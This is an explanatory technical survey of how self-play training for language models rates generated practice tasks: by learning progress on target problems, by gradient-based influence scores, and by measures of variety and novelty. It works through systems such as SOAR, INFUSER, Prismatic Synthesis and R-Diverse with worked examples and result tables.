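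The idea comes from research on artificial curiosity. Suppose a program explores an environment while learning to predict what it will observe. A reward for prediction error sends it towards things it can't yet predict, but some things, such as a television showing random noise, stay unpredictable however long it watches them. Researchers call this the *noisy TV problem*. Burda and colleagues tested a version of it in 2018 by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the television's picture at random. The agent's curiosity reward came from prediction error, and it learned to reach the goal much more slowly with the television present.

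In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a program for the fall in its prediction error instead of for the error itself. No predictor can average less than 1 bit of error per flip on a fair coin, so the error stays at 1 and progress is zero. On a pattern the program already predicts perfectly, the error stays at 0 and progress is also zero. If the error on a half-learned pattern falls from 0.6 to 0.4 bits, progress is 0.2 bits, and the program gets more reward for the pattern than for the coin, even though the coin has the larger error.

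In 2007 Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner built this into a robot that sorted its experiences into regions and favoured the regions where its predictions were improving fastest. The same idea applies to practising goals. As Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) define it in *MAGELLAN*, *learning progress* on a goal is

chance of success after k more attempts at the goal − chance of success now

In 2017, Graves and colleagues used progress scores to choose training tasks for neural networks. Their *prediction gain* is the fall in the network's loss on an example after one training step on that example. Other versions measure the fall on a fresh example of the same task, or on an example of the target task. An algorithm favoured the tasks on which the network had recently made the most progress per unit of computing time. The best scores halved training time in some cases, although choosing tasks at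 random was a surprisingly strong baseline.

Measured progress depends heavily on which examples the system retests. Suppose training on the ambiguous task D teaches the solver always to answer 6, as the answer key requires. Its solve rate on D rises from 0.5 to 1, so a score based on D would show a large gain, while a score based on target tasks would show none.

Progress scores also need enough attempts to avoid the noisy-TV problem. Many use the absolute change in performance, so that the solver also returns to tasks it is forgetting. If a task's chance of success stays at 0.5, estimates from eight attempts before training and eight after will still differ by about 0.20 on average through luck alone, and these scores will count that difference as progress. With 1,000 attempts each time, the false progress shrinks to about 0.02.

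### SOAR, step by step

SOAR, the system that Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) present in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, measures progress on target tasks directly. It starts with two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver, and has a two-level objective:

- Outer level: find the proposer whose tasks X give the highest expected accuracy on the target tasks, once a solver has trained on X.
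- Inner level: train the solver on X by reinforcement learning.

An exact solution would require differentiating through the solver's entire training run. SOAR avoids this by running the training and using the result as a reward. One outer step goes as follows.

1. The proposer writes 256 questions with answers, and the system divides them into four sets of 64. A filter checks the format, but nothing checks whether a question makes sense or its answer is right.
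2. The system draws 64 target problems at random and records the current solver's accuracy on them.
3. It trains four separate copies of the solver on each set, for ten updates of eight questions each. That makes 16 training runs.
4. Each set's reward is the average accuracy of its four copies minus the accuracy of the current solver. All 64 questions in the set share this reward, and the proposer becomes more likely to write questions like those in the better sets.
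5. The system normally discards the trained copies. But if the average reward over the last three steps exceeds 0.01, it *promotes* one of them to be the new solver. It takes the set with the highest reward and, from that set's four copies, the one with the median gain. It also saves the set's questions.

Suppose the current solver gets 1 of the 64 target problems right, and the four copies trained on one set get 2, 1, 3 and 2. The copies average 2, a gain of one problem, so the reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. The promotion threshold of 0.01 corresponds to an average gain of less than one problem.

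Promotion lets improvement accumulate and makes the proposer adapt. In one run, the reward fluctuated at first, then rose from step 18 to step 27 and triggered a promotion. It then dropped because the old questions helped the improved solver less, and rose again around step 80 as the proposer found new ones. The proposer never sees the target problems. When Sundaram and colleagues put example questions in its prompt in early trials, it often copied them.

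### A test on problems the solver had always failed

The target tasks were competition problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, had failed in all 128 attempts. Such problems give ordinary reinforcement learning little reward to learn from. Sundaram and colleagues found 719 of them in the MATH collection and 1,428 in HARP, and used half of each set for training and half for testing. They also set aside 316 from OlympiadBench, which SOAR never used as a target.

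A model can fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. If it has a 1-in-200 chance of success on each attempt, it has a 53% chance of failing all 128. Sundaram and colleagues say on their project page that chance failures like this explain why the untrained model solves some of these problems when tested again. Its *pass@32* on the MATH problems, the share solved at least once in 32 attempts, was 7.5%.

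To test the questions, the researchers trained fresh solvers on them together with the hard training problems. They compared SOAR with a proposer rewarded for "learnability", which here means Absolute Zero's 1 − p rule, not p(1−p). The table gives pass@32 on the test problems, with standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Added to the hard training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
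| Nothing | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 | 6.9 ± 2.7 |
| 128 questions from the learnability proposer | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 | 9.1 ± 5.2 |
| 128 questions from the SOAR proposer | 19.1 ± 3.7 | 11.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 4.0 (trained for MATH), 11.1 ± 2.9 (for HARP) |
| Questions SOAR saved at promotions | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 | 10.6 ± 2.7 (for MATH), 12.0 ± 3.0 (for HARP) |
| 128 human-written MATH questions | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 | 14.6 ± 1.4 |

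On MATH, training on the SOAR proposer's questions roughly doubled the solver's pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts. The gain amounts to about 34 more problems out of 360. Accuracy on a single attempt rose only from 0.5% to 1.6%, so the solver still failed on nearly every attempt. The proposer itself was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, so it had learned to write useful exercises without learning to solve the problems they prepare for.

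The comparison with the learnability proposer is less clear-cut than the averages suggest. One of its three training runs, or *seeds*, produced a proposer whose questions led to little or no progress on any of the three collections, while some of the others worked very well. SOAR's eight proposers, four for each target collection, gave more consistent results. But if one of the eleven proposers was bound to fail regardless of its reward, there was a 27% chance that it would be one of the three learnability proposers. The learnability reward was also averaged over each set of 64 questions to match SOAR, whereas Absolute Zero scores each task separately, which gives the proposer more information.

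Sundaram and colleagues also measured the questions themselves. They measured diversity with the Vendi Score, which can be read as the effective number of different questions among 128. They used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether each question was well posed and its answer correct.

| Questions from | Vendi Score | Well posed | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | 34.9 | 53.6% | 23.2% |
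| The SOAR proposer | 32.0 (MATH), 34.7 (HARP) | 70.0% | 36.5% |
| SOAR's promotions | 28.3 | 64.6% | 32.8% |
| The learnability proposer | 10.8 | 63.5% | 55.5% |

The paper gives the score for the promotion questions as 31.75 in its text and 28.33 in its table, but both figures are far above the learnability proposer's score. That proposer wrote the most correct answers, yet training on its questions led to less improvement, which the researchers attribute to its lack of variety. This is plausible, although the two proposers' questions may also have differed in subject and difficulty. The results also do not show that wrong answers are harmless, because nobody trained on the same questions with the answers corrected.

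SOAR's outer training mainly made the model more reliable at writing useful questions, which it could evidently already do. Solvers trained on the original model's questions sometimes did as well as those trained on SOAR's, but their results varied more on MATH. On OlympiadBench, the two groups' results mostly overlapped.

### Cost, noise and the need for targets

One SOAR run occupied 32 high-end GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, while training one fresh solver took about 96 GPU-hours. The paper includes a control that trains on the hard problems alone, with four times as many attempts at each. It reached 12.4% on MATH, well below SOAR, but its results varied widely and it used far less computing than SOAR, which used 16 to 20 times as much as an ordinary run. However, direct training was already getting worse in its later stages, so running it for longer would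 probably not have closed the gap. Sundaram's slides for a talk, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, report the same trends in new results with 8-billion-parameter models, but give no figures.

The gains that SOAR rewards are also small enough to be hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose each trained copy has a 2% chance of solving each of the 64 target problems. Its accuracy will vary by about 1.75 percentage points from run to run, and the average of four copies by about 0.9 points, which is nearly as large as the threshold for promotion. The promotion decision is steadier because it pools 48 training runs over three steps. But the proposer learns from differences between single sets, and many of those differences must be due to chance. More target problems or more copies would reduce the noise but take more compute.

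*CompassPlay* reports an independent attempt to apply SOAR to coding tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model. After training, average accuracy fell from 46.6% to 42.2% on coding and from 40.5% to 33.2% on mathematics. This was a single run of 20 outer steps, against SOAR's maximum of 200, and the researchers list five departures from the original method, so the result is only weak evidence against SOAR. It does suggest that SOAR is hard to apply in a new setting.

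A more basic objection is that this kind of score needs target tasks with known answers, and anybody who has those could train on them directly. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reply in *INFUSER* that scoring other tasks takes fewer target tasks than training on them would, and that a proposer can supply easier steps when the target tasks are too hard to train on. SOAR's results support the second argument. But on MATH and OlympiadBench, 128 human-written MATH questions did better than any that SOAR generated, so somebody who already has suitable easier problems may gain nothing from generating them.

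The targets also determine what counts as progress, so a skill they don't test earns no reward, however useful it is elsewhere. SOAR's gains on OlympiadBench are reassuring here, but all three collections consist of competition mathematics. *GASP*, a self-play method for coding, instead picks real "goalpost" questions that pose a hard exploration challenge for the model and uses them to guide the proposer. Someone must still supply the real problems and decide which ones matter.

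### Predicting progress from the past

If a solver has recently been improving at something, it may well continue to improve. Most measures of learning progress therefore use past improvement to estimate future improvement, which avoids training the solver just to score a task. But re-testing every goal takes a lot of computation when there are thousands of them, and testing only the goals the solver has just practised misses improvement that carries over to other goals.

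MAGELLAN uses a second copy of the solver's language model to predict the solver's chance of success at a goal, and trains this predictor on the results of recent attempts. It also keeps older versions of the predictor and measures progress as the absolute difference between the current and older predictions. Since the predictor represents similar goals in similar ways, a success at growing one plant also raises its estimates for other plants.

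Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN, which chooses the agent's goals, in a text-based world where the agent picks up objects, waters plants and feeds animals. They used 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible, such as growing a lion when there was no water for the plants its prey needed. A 248-million-parameter model practised for 500,000 episodes and reached 90% success in every category of possible goal. MAGELLAN was the only method to achieve this without expert-defined groups of goals. A method given such groups learned faster, but it had a large advantage because one group contained all the impossible goals.

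The predictions also worked on goals the agent had not practised. Their average error was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that keeps a separate record for each goal and assumes no chance of success on new ones. This could be useful in self-play, where nearly every task is new, but MAGELLAN selects from existing goals and doesn't write its own.

MAGELLAN's score relies on past progress to predict future progress. A goal that the solver has always failed shows no progress, even if the solver has just learned the last thing it needed to succeed. MAGELLAN therefore picks some goals at random throughout training, with the random share falling from 100% to 20%.

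### Influence scores

Another shortcut is to calculate what a very small training step would do without taking it. The *gradient* of a loss is the list of changes to the model's weights that would raise the loss fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task, g_ref the gradient for the target tasks, and η the size of the step. Then

fall in the target loss ≈ η · (g · g_ref)

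where the dot product g · g_ref multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If both gradients point in similar directions, a step that helps with the task also helps with the targets.

Suppose a model has two weights and the target gradient is (1, 0). If task C has the gradient (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 0.6, and a step on C helps. If task D has the gradient (0, 1), the dot product is 0, and a small step on D does nothing for the targets. A task with the gradient (3, 4) points the same way as C but has a dot product of 3, because its gradient is five times as long. *CompassPlay* and INFUSER therefore reward the *cosine* of the angle between the gradients, which is 0.6 for both (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4). But a task with a tiny gradient can have a high cosine and still teach very little.

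*CompassPlay* uses this score in Absolute Zero's coding set-up, with 32 mathematics problems as targets. The solver trains only on code, but the proposer gets a higher reward for coding tasks whose gradients point towards better mathematics performance. Averaged over three seeds, accuracy was 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with Absolute Zero's own reward. The mathematics scores varied by almost 3 points between seeds, so that gain is uncertain.

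Computing the gradients also makes each training step about 36% longer. After 69 GPU-hours of training with each reward, the advantage was only 1.0 point on coding and 0.7 on mathematics. *CompassPlay* did better by the end partly because its 200 steps used 95 GPU-hours instead of 71. It still uses far less compute than SOAR, and it gives each task its own score.

*CompassPlay* calculates gradients from how well the solver predicts a correct solution, but the solver trains by reinforcement learning. Gradients for reinforcement learning should therefore predict its progress better. In an ablation using single runs, however, they gave worse results for the same computing budget, perhaps because estimating them from a few attempts adds noise. Whatever the reason, a higher final score for the solver doesn't prove that the cosine measured each task's benefit accurately.

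INFUSER, by Chen and colleagues, follows the solver's real training more closely. Its proposer writes questions and answers from textbook passages, and the targets are 800 science questions. INFUSER calculates gradients from the solver's attempts and adjusts them for AdamW, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight changes. The adjustment matters because AdamW rescales each weight's change according to its past gradients, so the actual step may point in quite a different direction from the raw gradient.

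The resulting scores are noisy, since they rest on eight attempts per question. GRPO would make this worse, because dividing by a group's standard deviation turns tiny, accidental differences into full-sized rewards and penalties. INFUSER instead uses

advantage = (score − group mean) / (group's standard deviation + average standard deviation across groups)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the average across groups is 0.05, its advantages have a standard deviation of 0.17 instead of 1. Questions that the proposer can barely tell apart then have little effect on it.

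An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 40.6% on four general reasoning benchmarks, up from 34.4%. SPICE, which also writes questions from documents but rewards intermediate difficulty, reported 38.8%. With a 4-billion-parameter model the two were almost level, at 35.4% and 35.0%. SPICE's figures come from its own paper, and the systems differ in more than their rewards, so these comparisons are weak evidence about the influence score. INFUSER's 8-billion-parameter proposer, which learned alongside the solver, beat a fixed 32-billion-parameter one on mathematics and coding, which is better evidence.

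Methods that use influence scores still depend partly on the solve rate. In INFUSER, a question that the solver always or never gets right produces no gradient, and *CompassPlay* gives no alignment reward to such tasks. The cosine then ranks the remaining tasks.

Scoring tasks by how closely their gradients match a reference can also rank them badly. In its experiments with Lean theorems, *CompassPlay* had no outside solutions to use as targets, so it showed the proposer a theorem that the solver had already proved and used that proof's gradient as the reference. The surest way to match that gradient was to write the same theorem again, and by iteration 75, 96% of the eligible tasks were near-copies. Multiplying the score by a measure of novelty reduced that share to below 0.5%. The solver then proved 2,031 of the 3,323 target theorems, compared with 2,010 under a reward for difficulty. It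 reached 2,010 with 40% less compute, but each method was run only once, so the lead of 21 theorems could be due to chance.

### Benefits that arrive later

Some tasks improve a solver's results only after it has trained on other tasks. Suppose a target problem requires two techniques and the solver knows neither. SOAR's reward counts only correct final answers, so a set of tasks that teaches only one technique earns a reward of zero, even though training on a set for each technique would enable the solver to solve the problem. Partial credit on the target problems would help, as would easier targets that need only one technique.

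A longer trial before scoring would catch more of these benefits but require more compute. SOAR measures progress over ten updates, or slightly more after a promotion, while influence scores cover a single step. Chen and colleagues call their objective "myopic" for this reason. They argue that it suits a solver whose needs change during training, and that a full training run for every change to the proposer would take too much compute.

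Short trials can still find tasks with lasting value. In the MATH experiments, fresh solvers trained on SOAR's saved questions for 64 steps, then only on the hard problems, and kept improving after the switch. The questions had made the hard problems easier to learn from, which a ten-update trial doesn't measure. But SOAR had selected those questions because they also brought an immediate gain. A set that brings no immediate gain gives the proposer no reward, so the proposer isn't trained to write more like it.

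## Quality as variety

On the third view, quality is a property of the whole collection of tasks, whereas solve rates and influence scores rate tasks one at a time. A good collection is varied, and a new task is worth adding only if the collection has nothing similar.

The case for judging quality by variety is strongest when nobody knows what tasks the solver will face later. Measuring progress requires target tasks, but measuring variety does not, and it usually doesn't require training the solver either. A solver that has practised many kinds of reasoning is also more likely to have practised the kind it turns out to need. However, it is difficult to decide which tasks count as different.

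### Four levels of difference

Task C asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or by 10 but not by both. Here are three invented companions:

- C2: Count the multiples of exactly one of 6 and 10, up to 1,000.
- C3: One student puts a sticker on every sixth of 1,000 lockers, and another does the same to every tenth. How many lockers end up with exactly one sticker?
- E: How many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 have digits that add up to 10?

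C2 changes the wording of C, and C3 also changes the story, but the same calculation solves all three. E opens with the same words as C but needs a different method.

The cheapest measures compare wording. *Distinct-n* divides the number of different n-word sequences in a collection by the total number of such sequences, so printing every task twice halves it. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short word sequences two texts share. R-Zero uses BLEU to sort each batch of questions into clusters, and the proposer pays a penalty for each question:

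penalty = questions in its cluster / questions in the batch

By these measures, C3 looks new and E looks like a partial repeat of C, when in fact C3 is the repeat and E is new. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found the same error on a large scale. They sampled 200 questions that had passed R-Zero's filter in its fifth round and had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, group them by mathematical structure. The three largest types made up 59.5% of the sample, yet R-Zero's clustering split the largest type into 22 clusters. If a type contained 60 of 200 questions, the proposer's penalty would be 0.30 per question with all 60 in one cluster, but about 0.014 with them split evenly into 22.

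The next level is meaning. An encoder model turns each text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and texts about similar things get similar lists. The usual comparison is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The distance is 1 minus the similarity. C and C2 would be close together, but C3 might well be farther away because it mentions lockers.

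The third level is the skills that a solution needs. One way to compare them, described below, is to have a model write a program that solves each task and then compare the programs. The programs for C, C2 and C3 would be nearly the same, while the program for E would be different. The fourth level is the change each task makes to the model's weights. Two tasks are repeats at this level if training on either would push the weights in the same direction, even if the tasks look different to a person.

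### The Vendi Score

Any of these similarities must still be reduced to a single number for the collection. The most common choice, the mean distance over all pairs, barely distinguishes a collection with ten different tasks from one with a hundred. Suppose 100 tasks fall into equal groups, with identical tasks within each group and nothing in common between groups. The mean distance is 0.51 for two groups, 0.91 for ten and 1 for a hundred.

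Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on sets of 10,000 items, changing either the number of categories, how evenly the items filled them, or how far apart the categories were, one at a time. Several measures ranked the sets by variety more accurately than mean distance did for all three kinds of change. The best overall was Graph Entropy, which builds a network from the embeddings and measures its structure. The test doesn't show whether more varied sets train better models.

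The most common diversity measure in self-generated training is the *Vendi Score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022). They borrowed the idea from ecology, where a forest's diversity can be measured by its effective number of species. A forest with ten equally common species has an effective number of 10. If nearly all the trees belong to one species, the number is close to 1.

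To compute the score for n tasks, put the similarity of every pair in an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. The *eigenvalues* λ₁, …, λₙ of the result are numbers that add up to 1 and show how the collection divides among independent directions. Then

Vendi Score = exp( −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ )

where an eigenvalue of 0 contributes nothing. Take three tasks, of which two are identical and the third is unrelated to them:

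K/3 = (1/3) × [1 1 0; 1 1 0; 0 0 1]

The two identical tasks share one direction, which accounts for two thirds of the total, and the third task accounts for the rest, so the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The sum in the exponent is 0.270 + 0.366 = 0.637, and the score is e^0.637, or 1.89. Three unrelated tasks would score 3, and three identical tasks would score 1. If the first two tasks were half similar instead of identical, the score would be 2.75.

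The result is 1.89 rather than 2 because one task is repeated. Adding a third copy of that task lowers the score to 1.75, even though nothing has been removed. A low score may therefore mean that a collection lacks something or that it has too much of one thing, and deleting tasks can fix only the second problem.

The score also depends on how similarity is measured. For C, C2 and C3, it could be close to 3 if we compare their wording and close to 1 if we compare their solution programs. SOAR's proposer scored roughly 32 to 35 and its rival 11, each out of 128 questions. These scores can be compared with each other because the researchers measured both in the same way, but not with scores that used another encoder.

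### Measuring variety in the updates

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) measured similarity using gradients. They start from the same dot-product approximation as the influence scores. If the target is known, the best tasks are those whose gradients match the target's. If it is unknown, they propose spreading the gradients out so that some will help whatever the target turns out to be. For example, if every task has the gradient (1, 0), training does nothing for a target with the gradient (0, 1). An even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) helps with both targets, but half as much with each as training only on tasks that match it.

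Their measure, *G-Vendi*, takes four steps:

1. A small existing model with 0.5 billion parameters computes the gradient of its loss on each task's written solution. This model only supplies gradients and receives no training.
2. The program scales every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts.
3. A random projection compresses each gradient to 1,024 numbers while roughly preserving the dot products.
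4. The Vendi Score is computed with these dot products as the similarities.

For a model with two weights, the gradients need no compression and G-Vendi is easy to compute by hand. Gradients of (0.6, 0.8) and (3, 4) become identical after scaling, so G-Vendi is 1. Gradients of (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) have a dot product of 0.8, which gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38. Gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also score 1, although training on one task would undo training on the other, because G-Vendi counts the directions the gradients lie along and ignores their signs.

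A task with a tiny gradient counts as much as any other, as with the cosine in influence scores. The score also cannot exceed 1,024, the number of dimensions in the compressed gradients.

### Does variety predict what a model learns?

Jung and colleagues tested G-Vendi against older measures in about 300 training runs. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions, and another 1.5 million exercises in *natural language inference*, the task of judging whether one statement follows from another. The researchers drew 300 training sets of 10,000 to 100,000 examples from these pools. Random draws would all have been about equally varied, so they also built sets that were deliberately spread out or clustered. They trained a small model on each set and tested it on seven benchmarks unlike the examples used to seed the pool.

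The table gives *rank correlations* between each measure and these test results. A value of 1 means the measure and the tests ranked the training sets in the same order, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

| Measure | What it compares | Mathematics | Language inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | Model updates | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Skill-set entropy | Skills, as listed by a language model | 0.81 | not tested |
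| Vendi Score of embeddings | Meaning | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean distance between embeddings | Meaning | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of two-word sequences | Wording | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | How unpredictable the text is | −0.63 | 0.60 |

G-Vendi did best on both subjects, despite using a model about one fourteenth the size of the embedding model. Part of its lead over the measures of skill and wording variety may come from the experiment's design. The researchers used gradients and embeddings to pick the spread-out and clustered sets, so those two kinds of variety were sure to differ widely between sets. Variety of skills and wording differed only as a by-product.

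The crude measures also did strikingly well. The entropy of two-word sequences reached 0.74 in mathematics, presumably because problems that need different reasoning usually use different words. This connection holds when nobody is trying to raise the score, but a proposer rewarded for new wording can break it.

A second experiment pulled the levels apart on purpose. The same large model wrote two sets of mathematics problems, each time with some example problems and an invented persona in its prompt. *DiverseReason* used many examples and few personas, and *DiversePersona* the reverse. The first set therefore had more kinds of reasoning, and the second more topics and phrasings. These are the results for training sets of 10,000 problems:

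| | DiverseReason | DiversePersona |
|---|---|---|
| Example problems available | 10,000 | 100 |
| Personas available | 100 | 10,000 |
| G-Vendi | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| Vendi Score of embeddings | 22.0 | 24.5 |
| Performance on unseen benchmarks | 54.8 | 38.2 |

The embedding score was clearly higher for the less useful set. With 50,000 problems, the performance gap was even larger, 63.5 to 42.1, but the embedding scores were 30.8 and 31.2, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. These results come from one pair of sets built to expose the weakness. Across the 300 ordinary sets, embeddings were a decent guide.

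Jung and colleagues then used gradients to steer generation. *Prismatic Synthesis* clusters the existing problems by gradient, generates new ones, and keeps only those that fall in the emptier clusters. With ordinary prompting, adding more problems stopped helping between 50,000 and 100,000. Prompting with personas did best below 5,000 problems but levelled off in about the same range, so changing the persona seems to add useful variety only at first. Prismatic Synthesis kept improving the trained model beyond 100,000 problems.

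How far this carries over to self-play is uncertain. The models were trained to imitate solutions written by a much larger model, whereas a self-play solver usually learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. A task that such a solver always or never solves produces no update, but G-Vendi would still count it in full. The connection also holds only between datasets of similar quality. Jung and colleagues warn against using G-Vendi alone to compare datasets from different sources, and a proposer that is still being trained is in effect a new source every round.

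The benefit of variety also depends on the problems used for testing. On new problems from the two collections that had seeded the pool, the correlation between variety and performance was consistently weaker, and the size of the training set mattered more. For sets of 100,000 problems, very low variety hurt performance, but raising G-Vendi beyond about 40 didn't reliably help. On unfamiliar benchmarks, a varied set of 10,000 often beat a less varied set of 100,000. Variety is therefore less important when the developer knows exactly which kind of problem the model needs to solve.

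### Variety within a batch and novelty against history

In self-play the collection grows each round, so a batch can be judged both on its variety, meaning how much its questions differ from one another, and on its novelty, meaning how much they differ from everything the solver has already practised. A batch can have one without the other. If a proposer writes the same hundred unrelated questions in every round, each batch is varied but only the first is new. A batch of a hundred questions on one topic the solver has never met is new but has little variety.

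Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that R-Zero's repetition penalty fell steadily during training, which should have meant that its questions were becoming more varied. Instead, new questions increasingly resembled those of earlier rounds, and the skills needed within each round became more alike. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 71% of R-Zero's new questions as duplicates of earlier ones at the start of the comparison and 84% by the end. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports a similar gap between improving rewards and the learnable structure in the tasks.

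Those percentages are probably too high. The judge had instructions to count two problems as duplicates if they used the same core method, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. It also compared each question with its three nearest neighbours in a growing archive, so some rise was likely even if the proposer kept generating the same mix of questions. The comparison with R-Diverse, the paper's own system, is more informative because its archive also grew, yet its share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%. R-Diverse still had an advantage, because the program chose the neighbours with the same similarity measure that R-Diverse trains its proposer to lower.

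Li, He and colleagues call the two failures "diversity illusions". The *local* illusion arises because R-Zero's penalty compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to questions from earlier batches without penalty. The *surface* illusion arises because the penalty compares wording. In one of their examples, three questions ask in slightly different words how many arrangements of the letters of MATHEMATICS have no two vowels adjacent. In another, every question asks for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers, and only those numbers differ.

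That second set also shows that comparing methods can miss differences in difficulty. A solver can spot at once that the answer for the divisors 3, 4 and 5 is 3, but finding the answer for 3, 5 and 7, which is 54, takes some work. One program solves both, so a measure based on programs counts them as the same task even if the solver can do only one of them.

### Remedies for repetition

R-Diverse addresses the surface illusion by comparing solution programs. A code-writing model turns each question into a short Python function that takes the numbers as inputs and replaces names such as "apples" with neutral variables. A code encoder then embeds each function, and the similarity of two questions is the cosine similarity of their embeddings. By this measure, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits is almost identical to one about cars and motorcycles.

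For the local illusion, R-Diverse keeps the embeddings of all earlier training questions in a memory and subtracts a second penalty from the proposer's reward:

memory penalty = ½ · max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ · max(0, mean similarity − 0.25)

The first term catches copies of a single stored question, and the second catches questions in an area the proposer has already worked over. Other systems use only one of these. OpenSIR, which Kwan, Leang and colleagues (2025) describe in *OpenSIR*, rewards the distance to the nearest earlier problem. *GASP* tracks the average distance to everything in storage, averaged over the new batch. Invented similarities show how much the choice matters:

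| New question | Highest similarity | Mean similarity | Distance to nearest | Average distance | R-Diverse penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of one stored question, unlike the rest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| No close match, but in a crowded area | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| Unlike anything stored | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0 |

Average distance to the stored questions rates an exact copy of one nearly as new as a question unlike any of them. Distance to the nearest stored question catches the copy but is a poor measure of crowding, meaning how many stored questions are close to the new one. R-Diverse penalises both copying and crowding. Its reward for difficulty is at most 0.5, so the memory penalty for a copy cancels at least half of that reward.

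Li, He and colleagues trained models of 4 and 8 billion parameters for five rounds and averaged their scores on seven mathematics tests. The smaller model's average rose from 42.6 to 52.6 with R-Diverse. With R-Zero it peaked at 49.1 in the third round and fell to 42.9 by the fifth. The larger model's average rose from 49.2 to 56.5 with R-Diverse, while with R-Zero it peaked at 54.7 and ended at 53.1. Removing the memory component lowered the smaller model's average by 3.0 points, and removing the program comparison lowered it by 2.1. The memory component also includes replaying old questions to the solver, which contributed 1.4 points by itself, so part of the gain came from less forgetting.

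R-Diverse describes its improvement as steady, and the averages rise every round. For the smaller model, though, the steady rise depends on one test, the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 questions. The score on that test went from 2.2 to 6.3 to 16.0 to 11.0 over the last four rounds. Without it, the five averages are 55.2, 58.1, 58.1, 57.6 and 59.5. R-Diverse still avoids the collapse, but most of the gain came in the first two rounds.

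Pushing for variety didn't make the questions too easy or too hard for the solver, and they got harder as it improved. In each round, the solver they were meant for got between 47% and 51% of them right. The first-round solver's success rate fell from 55% on first-round questions to 41% on fifth-round ones.

Another way to measure novelty is to learn what familiar questions look like. *OCNR* (Lee et al., 2026) trains a "Seen Detector" on the problems the solver has already used, represented by the solver's internal activity. This *one-class* detector learns the boundary of the familiar from familiar examples alone, since nobody can supply a fair sample of everything unfamiliar. *OCNR* then penalizes the proposer for problems inside the boundary. Because the representation comes from the solver, this measure of novelty depends partly on the learner, unlike one that uses a fixed encoder.

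An outside comparison found a smaller advantage for both methods. Li, Huang and colleagues reran R-Zero, R-Diverse and OCNR on the same 4-billion-parameter model and took the best of five rounds for each. The mathematics averages were 49.1 for R-Zero, 49.8 for R-Diverse and 49.6 for OCNR. R-Diverse therefore led R-Zero by 0.7 points, compared with 3.5 in its own paper. The comparison is a little unfair to R-Diverse and OCNR because choosing the best round hides the later declines they are meant to prevent. But it suggests that remembering old questions mostly protects early gains and adds little to them.

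Li, Huang and colleagues' system, R-Quest, has a language model judge repetition directly. The model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch, and the question loses its difficulty reward if any of them is the same type of task. If a share p of the batch has that type, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − p)⁸, which is 43% when p is 10% and 6% when p is 30%. The more common a type is, the less of its reward it keeps.

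R-Quest scored 51.6 in the five-round comparison and achieved its best score in the last of ten rounds. It has no memory of earlier rounds, so memory may not be essential if the comparison within the batch is good enough. But R-Quest also screens out invalid questions, which could account for much of its advantage.

### Coverage of a map

Instead of comparing questions with each other, a system can compare them with a fixed map of the subject. Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, built one for Prism, a system unrelated to Prismatic Synthesis. He embedded about 12,500 human-written competition problems and sorted them into 128 clusters. During training, Prism assigns each new question to the nearest cluster and keeps a running count of visits that carries over from round to round. The proposer's reward is

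difficulty score × (1 + 5 · exp(−visits to the cluster / average visits per cluster))

Among equally difficult questions, one in an unvisited cluster receives 6 times the basic reward, one in a cluster with an average number of visits receives 2.8 times, and one in a heavily visited cluster receives little more than the basic reward. The difficulty score peaks at a solve rate of 0.75 and is zero below 0.5 and above 0.9.

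Mishra then placed the questions from three proposers on the map. The last column shows the effective number of clusters, which is defined like the effective number of species and calculated from his entropy figures.

| Proposer | Clusters in use | Share of questions in the ten largest | Effective number of clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61% | 31 |
| R-Zero | 65 | 80% | 13 |
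| Prism | 107 | 42% | 56 |

R-Zero's training made the proposer's questions less varied than those of the model it started from. One cluster held 951 of its questions, nearly all about when one polynomial divides another. Prism's figures are less surprising because Mishra measured coverage on the same map he used for the reward. He acknowledges that an independent measure would be better.

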